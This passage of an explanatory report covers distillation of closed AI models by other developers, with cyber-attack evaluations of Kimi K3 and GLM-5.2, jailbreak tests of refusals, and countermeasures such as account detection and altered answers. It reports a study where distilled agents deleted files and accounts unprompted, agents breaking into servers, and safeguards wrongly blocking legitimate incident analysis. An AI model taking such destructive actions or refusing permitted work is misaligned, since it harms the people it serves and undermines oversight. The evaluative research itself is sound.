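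A 2025 trial studied novices doing laboratory work with help from language models. According to Homeland Security News Wire, SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts to learn why the models had not helped more, and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. The novices' lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. The finding is only partly reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice in the next model, whereas a person needs time to acquire hands-on skill. The models in the trial are now more than a year old.

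### Cyber skill in the released models

Testers can measure cyber skill more directly, because an attack on a simulated network either works or fails. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attempt AISI's 32-step attack on a company network in July 2026 and updated their assessment in August. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model.

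K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. A real network would usually be harder to attack, since the simulated one has no defenders, doesn't penalise an attacker for setting off alarms and contains a route that its designers built in deliberately.

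K3 did worse on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 achieved it on none.

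The American models were tested with their providers' filters switched off, so their scores show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacking the network. K3 may therefore be more useful to someone without special access than its scores suggest. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since published the weights.

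CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 more broadly a few weeks earlier, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the scores below. CAISI again switched off the closed models' filters for the capability tests.

| What the test measures | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
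| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Exploit development (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 had roughly caught up on answering science questions, although every model scores over 90% on the first test, which leaves little room for difference. It was still well behind on long practical tasks, whether or not they involved hacking.

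### Why K3 is weaker at exploits

The Decoder suggests that distillation itself may explain K3's poor exploit scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, K3 would resemble Claude in programming, general knowledge and agentic tasks, but its training data would have included very little on exploits.

This idea is reasonable, and it would be good news for providers if correct. Their filters would then limit what distillers can learn as well as what ordinary customers can ask. The idea also fits the difference between the two cyber tests, since K3 did relatively better on the network attack, where general planning matters more. But there are several other explanations, and some fit the evidence at least as well.

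GLM-5.2 gives one reason to doubt that providers' filters keep exploit skill from passing to distilled models. The security agencies also accuse its developer, Z.AI, of distilling American models. GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5 on both ExploitBench and PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, which is harmless work that no provider blocks. Its weakness against GPT-5.5 therefore looks like a general weakness at long, unfamiliar programming tasks. GLM-5.2 fell further behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench than on PortBench, so the filters may still explain part of that gap, although scores on different tests are hard to compare this closely.

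Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of an attack but could not finish the rest, and it solved none of the challenges in a suite of long scenarios. In AISI's test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the network attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan and persist over a long task, and the same uncertainty applies to K3.

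Timing may explain more than either. AISI measured some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer that runs four to seven months behind would not have matched those jumps by July, with or without distillation. K3's 32% on ExploitBench also looks much less unusual beside the 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8 in CAISI's test than beside the leading models' 76%. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score differed by about three points between the two assessments.

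An earlier Moonshot model had the same imbalance. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by three points on graduate-level science questions, seven on ordinary software repairs and 15 on CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, according to CAISI. So the weakness can't have started with answers from Claude Fable 5, the model that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling to build K3. This does not rule out The Decoder's explanation, because Moonshot could have been distilling older Claude models at the time.

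Another possibility is that Moonshot didn't train K3 much on hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, specifically for hacking. In August Z.AI warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. A developer can do this training without a closed model's answers. An exploit either runs or fails, so the task is well suited to reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

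Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with the developers of open models, responded by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which quotes him, argues that the threat may be overstated, because K3 failed to execute code on any of the 41 tasks. But K3's result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3 if the later model had training that K3 lacked.

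These tests all measure finished models, so none of them shows how much of a model's skill comes from distillation. Nobody outside the companies knows how K3 or GLM-5.2 would have scored without answers from closed models. Training on Claude's records of agents at work might account for many of K3's 17 steps or almost none. Comparing two copies of the same model, one trained with a closed model's answers and one without, would settle this only if the comparison included the cyber tests.

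### Whether the student learns to refuse

A provider's filters and account checks stay on its own servers, so the student model doesn't get them. The developer of an open-weight model can build filters for its own website, but people who download the weights don't have to use them. Once the weights are public, the only safeguard that goes with them is whatever refusal behavior the developer has trained into the model.

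Ordinary distillation does little to teach a student model to refuse harmful requests. A developer who wants useful training data asks questions that the teacher will answer, so the data contains few refusals to imitate. Distillation may even weaken refusals that the student had already learned. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) took small models whose developers had already trained them to refuse and distilled larger models from the same families into them, using only harmless instructions. It then tested how often each student complied with harmful requests.

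They ran the distillation in two formats, one in plain text and one with the special markers a chatbot uses to separate the user's words from its own. For comparison, they trained students on the dataset's own answers without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, that each student complied with.

| Student | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
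|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion weights | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Every student complied with harmful requests more often after distillation in the chat format, and the Llama student did so more than three times as often as before. Qwen's refusals fell just as much when it was trained without a teacher, so the teacher did not cause its decline. Further training on harmless material seems to weaken a model's refusals whoever wrote the material, although Llama's and Gemma's refusals fell more with a teacher. This probably also explains why the Shanghai group's student did worse on one of its safety tests after training on o1's mathematics.

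These students were tiny, and they learned from the teacher's full probabilities as well as from text, which a customer of a closed model couldn't do. A large developer would also normally do its own safety training after distillation and could repair the damage. It could even use distillation for the repair, because refusals can pass from teacher to student if the developer wants them to. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a method that trained four models with a teacher that refused nearly everything, including harmless questions. The students acquired the teacher's safety features but not its tendency to refuse harmless requests.

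The released models suggest that the developer's wishes matter a good deal. According to Just Security, CAISI asked one DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams and it never refused, whereas similar American models refused almost every such request. GLM-5.2, by contrast, refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. Washington accuses both companies of distilling Claude, so distilling Claude can't explain the difference between their models.

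GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how the request was worded. It never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop exploits as an agent but didn't state a malicious purpose. Treating these requests differently from openly malicious ones is understandable, since security researchers also write exploits, but an attacker can leave out the motive.

The evidence on weapons-related questions is thinner. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows willingness to help but is little evidence of how useful the help would be. The American models also had their providers' filters switched on, so part of the difference may come from those filters, which no open-weight model can carry with it, rather than from weaker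 refusal training.

### Whether the student picks up bad habits

A student model might also inherit a teacher's unsafe behaviour from training data that looks clean. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* describes an April 2026 study in Nature that found this effect, which researchers call subliminal learning. Students acquired traits ranging from a love of owls to giving murderous advice, even though the researchers had removed everything related to those traits from the data.

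*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) looked for the same effect in agents. The researchers made an open model prone to deleting files and accounts when milder actions were available. The model then wrote plans for tasks that did not call for deletion, such as reading files or producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest.

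On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of that increase came from the format of the plans, which taught the student to act at once instead of investigating. A control student, whose teacher wrote in the same format but preferred reversible actions, chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time. In a longer test, where the agents could investigate first and their commands took effect, the student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model.

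The effect seems real but unreliable. Three training runs of the same experiment gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, and these figures are lower than those from the researchers' first evaluation, which used only 20 tasks. Dang and colleagues could not identify what in the data transmitted the behavior. A second model checked the remaining plans for signs of destructive intent and removed only one of 1,200, and the student models trained on the rest were no safer. However, when a task explicitly forbade deletion, the student models nearly always complied.

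A student model can inherit weakened refusals in a similar way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compared a teacher whose refusals had been weakened with a student trained only on its answers to harmless questions. They divided the student's rise in compliance with harmful requests by the teacher's, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the full effect had passed to the student. In the most extreme case for Qwen2.5, the teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and the student with 60%, a ratio of 0.61. For Llama 2, the ratio was between 0.25 and 0.32 when the teacher had lost most of its refusals, and close to zero when the teacher was only moderately compromised.

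These numbers should not be applied to Claude and Kimi. König and colleagues used a teacher and student that began as the same model, and earlier research suggests that the effect may disappear between very different models. Dang and colleagues still found a smaller increase, from 16.2% to 25.5%, when a Llama model taught a Qwen model, but one of the three runs ended below the starting point. More importantly, researchers had deliberately introduced faults into the teachers in both studies. When König and colleagues used unaltered teachers, the students complied with only 2% and 6% of harmful requests, almost as few as the teachers themselves.

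If habits do pass between models from different companies, a student of Claude might pick up some of Claude's caution. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions, and its student chose a reversible action in 82.7% of cases where the task called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. They had not removed reversible actions from the training data, so the student may have learned the preference through ordinary imitation. The result is still a reason not to assume that a distilled model will be less safe than its teacher in every respect. Subliminal learning seems a more serious danger for a developer that distils an open model of doubtful origin than for one that distils Claude.

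### Why published refusals don't hold

Anyone who has a student model's weights can train away its refusals, so even a student that refuses perfectly at release may not do so for long. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from the open-weight models it tested was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable actors. Many people don't have to do it themselves. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed.

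CAISI therefore treats its results on GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since it tested only misuse through prompting. Refusals may still deter a casual user who doesn't know that altered versions exist, but they offer little protection against the person a weapons-assistance prohibition is mainly about, someone prepared to spend months on an attack.

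People can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, whether or not its developer distilled a closed one. K3's refusals would be just as easy to remove if Moonshot had trained it without any answers from Claude. Anthropic is right that a distilled model's safeguards are unlikely to survive publication, but the cause is publishing the weights, not distillation. Distillation makes the problem worse only to the extent that it adds dangerous skill to the model, and nobody has measured how much it adds for a model of K3's size.

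A provider can sometimes catch misuse that no one could see in a downloaded model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found, banned and reported accounts that used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". But a closed model's safeguards can also block legitimate work. The same article reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, safeguards on closed Claude models misclassified Hugging Face's analysis of the attack as an attack and blocked it, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate.

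Some researchers are trying to build refusals that survive tampering. Guerra considers this the ideal solution but says it's unclear whether they will succeed. Guerra also says that people can get around the safeguards on closed models. Few developers of open-weight models test for the risks that publication creates. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of such models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one had gone through all four kinds of evaluation they recommend, and most had gone through none.

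## How far providers and governments can stop it

Anyone can strip the refusals from a published model, so a provider that wants to contain a dangerous capability has to act before another developer trains on its model's answers. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI urged American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with one another. Providers also check who their customers are and hide their models' reasoning traces. No provider appears to have published figures on how well these measures work. The available measurements come from academic experiments, which usually use open models as substitutes for closed ones.

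### Checking who the customer is

A provider can ask for identity documents, a company registration or a verified payment method before it sells access. According to Help Net Security, the agencies want providers to make these checks stricter. The checks are most useful against someone who opens hundreds of accounts, because each account needs its own plausible identity. That makes accounts more expensive, but there are no public figures on how many distillers the checks turn away.

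The provider can only check customers who deal with it directly. It may also sell through cloud companies and through aggregators, which offer many companies' models through a single interface. The agencies say that some aggregators automatically obscure the user's identity, and that resellers known as "transfer stations" help Chinese companies get around geographic restrictions. The intermediaries would therefore have to check their customers too, but an advisory isn't binding on them. Stricter checks also take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and some small firms and students would struggle to produce the right documents.

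### Spotting unusual traffic

According to Help Net Security, the agencies recommend looking for accounts that are busy around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once, single subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a whole company, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Many honest customers show some of these signs, such as a software company that leaves its agents running overnight.

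Even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag many honest customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 20 million accounts and distillers control 24,000 of them, the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in February. A detector that flags 95% of the distillers' accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones would flag 22,800 distiller accounts and about 20,000 honest ones. The total number of accounts and both rates are assumptions.

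- Distillers' accounts flagged: 0.95 × 24,000 = 22,800
- Honest accounts flagged: 0.001 × 19,976,000 ≈ 20,000

The probability that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is therefore 22,800 / (22,800 + 20,000), or about 53%. If the provider closed every flagged account, almost half of the closures would be mistakes. For mistakes to make up only 1% of closures, the detector could wrongly flag only about 230 honest accounts, or one in 87,000.

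The detector would also miss 1,200 of the distillers' accounts. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each. At that average, the missed accounts would collect about 800,000 exchanges in total, 80 times as many as Jiang used to train a student model.

Providers can improve on these figures by investigating groups of accounts. One account that sends thousands of similar prompts may belong to a researcher, but a hundred accounts that send the same prompts and share a payment method are much less likely to have an innocent explanation. Resellers make groups harder to judge, because a single reseller's accounts may carry both a distiller's requests and those of ordinary customers. Staff can also review flagged accounts before closing them. At ten minutes each, 42,800 reviews would take about 7,100 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people, which a large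 AI company could easily afford.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. An honest customer can answer a request for identification or appeal a ban. But the agencies also suggest moving suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. In the example, about 20,000 honest customers would then get worse answers than they had paid for and wouldn't know to complain.

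### Conversations bought from third parties

Some training data never passes through an account that a distiller controls. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying conversation logs from third-party services that use American models. For instance, a company that runs a writing assistant on Claude can keep a copy of each question its users ask and each answer they get. A developer that buys these copies gets prompt-answer pairs, just as it would by querying Claude directly.

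Account-level detection fails here because the account behaves like any legitimate customer's. The users are real, they ask varied questions at a human pace, and the company that holds the account has an ordinary business. The sale takes place later, outside the provider's systems, so better detection can't solve the problem.

A provider can forbid its business customers to sell their logs, audit the largest customers, and cut off any it catches selling. But the contract doesn't bind the buyer, and the provider can enforce it only after learning of a sale. A developer that distills from bought logs can't choose the questions, so one that wants reasoning about difficult mathematics may have to buy a great many requests for help with emails. No public source gives the size of the trade in logs, so it is unclear how much of the suspected distillation it could replace.

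### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can limit what every customer receives, so it does not need to identify which customers are distilling its models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning so that other developers learn less from it.

Jiang tested nine defences of this general kind. One deleted the working and left only the final answer, two limited the answer's length, three paraphrased answers to different degrees, and three replaced a share of them with plausible wrong ones. The table gives the strictest version of each type. The last column shows how much the teacher's own mathematics score fell when the defence was applied to its answers, a measure of the harm to ordinary customers.

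| Defence | Student's mathematics (%) | Student's programming (%) | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Teacher's loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | none |
| Working deleted | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 84% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13% |
| Answers heavily paraphrased | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 8% |
| Errors in 30% of answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 24% |

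Deleting the teacher's reasoning was the only defence that made a large difference, and only in mathematics. It also reduced the teacher's score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang takes this as proof that the defence hurts customers as much as distillers, but that is too strong for commercial models. A model such as o1 reasons in private before showing its answer, so hiding the reasoning doesn't make the answer wrong.

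The fall to 12.6% is rather strange because, by Jiang's description, the defence removed the working after the teacher had written it, which should have left correct final answers intact. The deletion may often have damaged the answers too. If so, the student was trained partly on damaged answers, and some of its decline came from them rather than from the missing working.

Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning is a milder measure, and probably a weaker one. Allouah and colleagues found that a student model learned almost as much primary-school mathematics from summaries of closed models' reasoning as from a small open model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also prevents customers from checking how the model reached its conclusion.

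### Altering the answers

The table also shows the limits of altering answers discreetly. Heavy paraphrasing did not make the student worse at mathematics, and it lowered the teacher's programming score by about 12% because the rewriting sometimes broke the code. Deliberate errors mainly reduced the student's conversational ability.

Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from the same family, and a distiller who trained on everything it received. A more careful distiller would probably lose even less. Jiang also doesn't report the student's scores before training, saying only that it was substantially worse at mathematics after training on answers without the working. If undefended distillation taught the student little, the other defences had little to remove.

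Allouah and colleagues tested two subtler methods, which change the teacher's choice of words as it generates text. Antidistillation sampling uses a small substitute student to estimate which words would teach a student most, then steers the teacher away from them. Product-of-Experts, which Allouah and colleagues devised, mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and s(v) is the weaker model's, the released probability is proportional to q(v)^(1−γ) · s(v)^γ, where γ sets the strength of the defence.

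Suppose the teacher gives two possible words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the weaker model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With γ at 0.65, the value in one of the tests, the teacher produces the first word only about 48% of the time, instead of 80%. The defence works by making the teacher write more like the weaker model, so some loss of quality is unavoidable.

The table shows the results for an ordinary student, trained directly on the altered answers, and an adaptive student, whose developer adjusted its training in response to the defence.

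| Test and defence | Teacher (%) | Ordinary student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | about 57 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
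| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's GSM8K score by 23 points and the adaptive student's by about five, roughly as much as it lowered the teacher's. Allouah and colleagues allowed their adaptive student only a simple adjustment and no new queries, so they regard its recovery as a minimum. A provider would also take 1.6 to 3.9 times as long to produce each answer, which would be very expensive at the scale of Claude or ChatGPT.

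In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report much better results. They had a second language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning so that it kept its meaning and correct answer but was poor training material for a student model. They used an automated search to find the most effective instructions for the rewriter. Students trained on the rewritten reasoning scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and accuracy fell by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones. The researchers also tried two ways of adapting the student's training to the rewriting, and both made the student worse.

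Jiang's paraphraser was instructed only to reword the answers, while this rewriter was instructed to make them less useful for training, which may explain why only the rewriter succeeded. But a provider could not expect the accuracy gain that Ma and colleagues found. Their teacher, which had only seven billion weights, improved by about 22% on MATH because the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, corrected its mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no better model to correct it with, and would have to pay for a second model to process every answer. Allouah and colleagues also found that this kind of rewriting can make the reasoning significantly less readable. The students were small, and all of them learned by imitation, so the results don't cover students trained by having a closed model grade their attempts.

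### Making extra accounts less useful

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different defence, which does not reduce the quality of each answer. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The random choices are generated from a starting number called a seed. Under this defence, the provider groups questions by meaning and counts how many from each group an account has asked. The group and the count determine the seed.

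A customer with one account notices nothing, because the seed changes with every question. But if fifty accounts each ask their first question about the same kind of problem, all fifty answers start from the same seed and tend to resemble one another. The distiller pays for all fifty but gets much less variety than fifty different seeds would give.

In the simplest version, which ignores differences between questions, K accounts that each collect T answers get only T different answers between them, instead of KT. The usual bound on a student's error on new problems then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 100 accounts, the bound is ten times as large as it would be without the defence. Differences between real questions make the effect smaller in practice.

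Diao and colleagues tested it with Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, as the teacher. The teacher answered ten wordings of each question, either independently or with shared seeds.

| Test | Student | Before training (%) | Ordinary answers (%) | Shared seeds (%) | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 26% |
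| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 19% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 44% |

The student models still learned more than half of what they otherwise would have. Even so, this seems the most practical of the altered-answer methods, because the provider doesn't need to identify which accounts belong to distillers and so can't wrongly flag honest users. The honest users most harmed would be researchers who test a model from many accounts, and Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access.

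The method is weaker against a distiller with broad interests, whose questions fall into many groups, and the campaigns Anthropic describes covered coding, reasoning and tool use. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a distiller might adapt, and they offer no formal guarantee against one who does. They did not test long agent sessions, which quickly diverge because each command depends on earlier results.

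The security agencies recommend a broader mix of countermeasures, which according to Help Net Security includes shallower reasoning, inconsistent style, correct information reached by varying routes, and differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs. Jiang considers the noise needed for differential privacy impractically large for text. The technique was designed to hide individual records in a dataset, but a distiller wants the model's general skill, which any useful answer reveals. The agencies also say that Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures. They advise providers that alter a model's answers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, who could otherwise badly misjudge what the unaltered model can do.

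### Sharing warnings between companies

A distiller can spread its requests over several providers so that each sees only a small share of them. The agencies say that Chinese companies do this deliberately and switch automatically to another route when one provider blocks them. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud companies and aggregators compare network addresses, domains, query volumes and timing. According to Tom's Hardware, the major Western developers pledged earlier in 2026 to work together against distillation.

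There is no public data on what information sharing between providers has achieved. Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models suggests that sharing has been incomplete. If the report is right, Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences worked well enough to make Moonshot switch. Better sharing might have helped Google and Meta block Moonshot too, though it could still have used the strongest open-weight models.

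Sharing lists of flagged customers also makes mistakes more harmful. A customer wrongly flagged by one company can normally go to another. If all the companies act on the same list, the customer may lose access to every leading closed model, so customers would need a common appeals process.

### What Washington has done

The advisory's recommendations are not binding. The April memorandum from Kratsios, which appears to be the main White House document specifically about distillation, is addressed to officials and is not a law. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, a sanctions bill that a House committee advanced in April.

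Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July. Tom's Hardware found no official sanctions in mid-September, and no Chinese company appears to have been penalised specifically for distillation since then. China's threat of countermeasures may be one reason.

Washington could also put the companies on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to obtain a licence before sending them American technology. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* notes that the Commerce Department listed Z.AI in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, which Z.AI disputed. According to the security agencies, Z.AI had nonetheless distilled billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. Listing a company makes its legitimate purchases harder, but doesn't stop it from reaching a chatbot through a reseller.

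Diplomacy has produced even less. China made no specific promise at the July meeting in Chengdu. The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026) reports that Washington also wanted to raise distillation at talks planned for September, and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" against AI-directed cyberattacks. A Treasury spokesperson denied that any meeting was planned. The two governments agreed later that month to a dialogue on AI, but neither has announced a commitment on distillation.

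The release of the models themselves may be a more promising subject for that dialogue. In The Straits Times' *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering curbs on overseas access to their most powerful models, because what Anthropic's Mythos could do had made them worried about hacking. Such curbs would keep a dangerous model from foreign users whether or not its developer had distilled an American one. The US government was reportedly considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Those limits would reduce the commercial reward for publishing a distilled model but would do little to deter someone who wanted to use it for an attack.

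The American government can also restrict access to a closed model, as it did in June 2026, when export controls temporarily took Claude Fable 5 off the market. Distillation requires querying the model, so a complete suspension is the surest defence while it lasts, but it also cuts off every honest customer. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the restriction didn't prevent it.

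### The chip rule

The US government's most forceful recent measure regulates computing power. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips or related technology to a data centre that they know gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, 2026). Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, a French version of the November Reuters story, puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already provided such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027 according to VOA. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

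The threshold separates pretraining from fine-tuning quite well. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, assuming $2 an hour per chip, which implies about 2.8 million chip-hours. On 750 similar chips, that run would take five months. Training the same model on another 32 billion tokens of a teacher's answers would take about 6,000 chip-hours, or eight hours on those 750 chips. A larger model would take longer at both stages, but the contrast would remain. A company below the threshold could therefore fine-tune a model on Claude's answers but would struggle to pretrain a competitive flagship.

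Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects measures against distillation to affect Chinese developers sooner than limits on overseas computing will, because such measures hamper the post-training used for intermediate releases. The computing limits should matter more for the next generation of flagship models.

The two measures also reinforce each other. As the Zyphra researcher argued, a developer that loses access to a closed model can generate training data with its own model instead, but this takes more computing power. The chip rule makes that harder. But it also gives developers who still have access more reason to distill, since using a strong model's answers saves computing power.

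The rule goes further than anything Washington has asked of AI providers. National Law Review says that exporters should obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and that if the centre refuses to provide them, the exporter must resolve this warning sign before proceeding. The September advisory places no comparable duty on a provider or aggregator that sells a model's answers. To make distillation harder, a government could require similar checks of cloud companies and aggregators, but these would have to cover far more customers, because millions of people buy access to chatbots and relatively few companies rent hundreds of advanced chips.

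### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The best sign that providers' defences work is Z.AI's missed November release of GLM-5.5, which one anonymous source partly blamed on safeguards against distillation. The same source said Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times.

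If the source is right, safeguards contributed to a delay from November towards the end of December, before the chip rule could have had much effect. Safeguards may have set Z.AI back a few weeks so far, and perhaps less, since they only partly explain that delay. The chip rule would account for most of any further delay.

There could be other causes. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a developer that scales up so much can easily miss a deadline regardless of what Anthropic does. Z.AI was also short of American chips long before November because it was on the Entity List. And someone close to a late project might prefer to blame a foreign competitor. Reuters nevertheless states in its own words that the efforts against distillation have slowed Chinese AI development. That is plausible, but the published evidence for it is anonymous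 testimony about two companies.

The effect of safeguards on Moonshot is less clear. A source in Boursorama's report says they also slowed the company's work, but does not say by how much. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace its next major model would be due around January 2027. Another source expects Kimi K4 to slip to about mid-2027 and attributes the delay to computing power. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and expects the interval between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

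Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its processors. Comparing these developers over the next year may therefore give a rough indication of what is causing the delay. If developers with enough domestic chips also fall behind, safeguards against distillation become a more likely cause. If only the companies that rented computing power abroad fall behind, the chip rule probably explains most of the delay.

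Even if the safeguards turn out to have caused months of delay, this would show only that providers can slow large-scale distillation. Collecting billions of tokens takes many accounts, steady access and money, and a provider can detect each of these or make it more expensive. Small-scale distillation needs almost none of them. Nie and colleagues' student model almost matched its teacher in one narrow skill after training on 2,000 worked answers, about as many as three average accounts in Anthropic's February report collected together. That student was learning primary-school mathematics from a closely related model, so a skill relevant to weapons may not transfer as easily. But if it did, a provider that had blocked 99% of the distillation traffic could still have sold enough answers to teach it.

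## Whether an open model can be traced to its teacher

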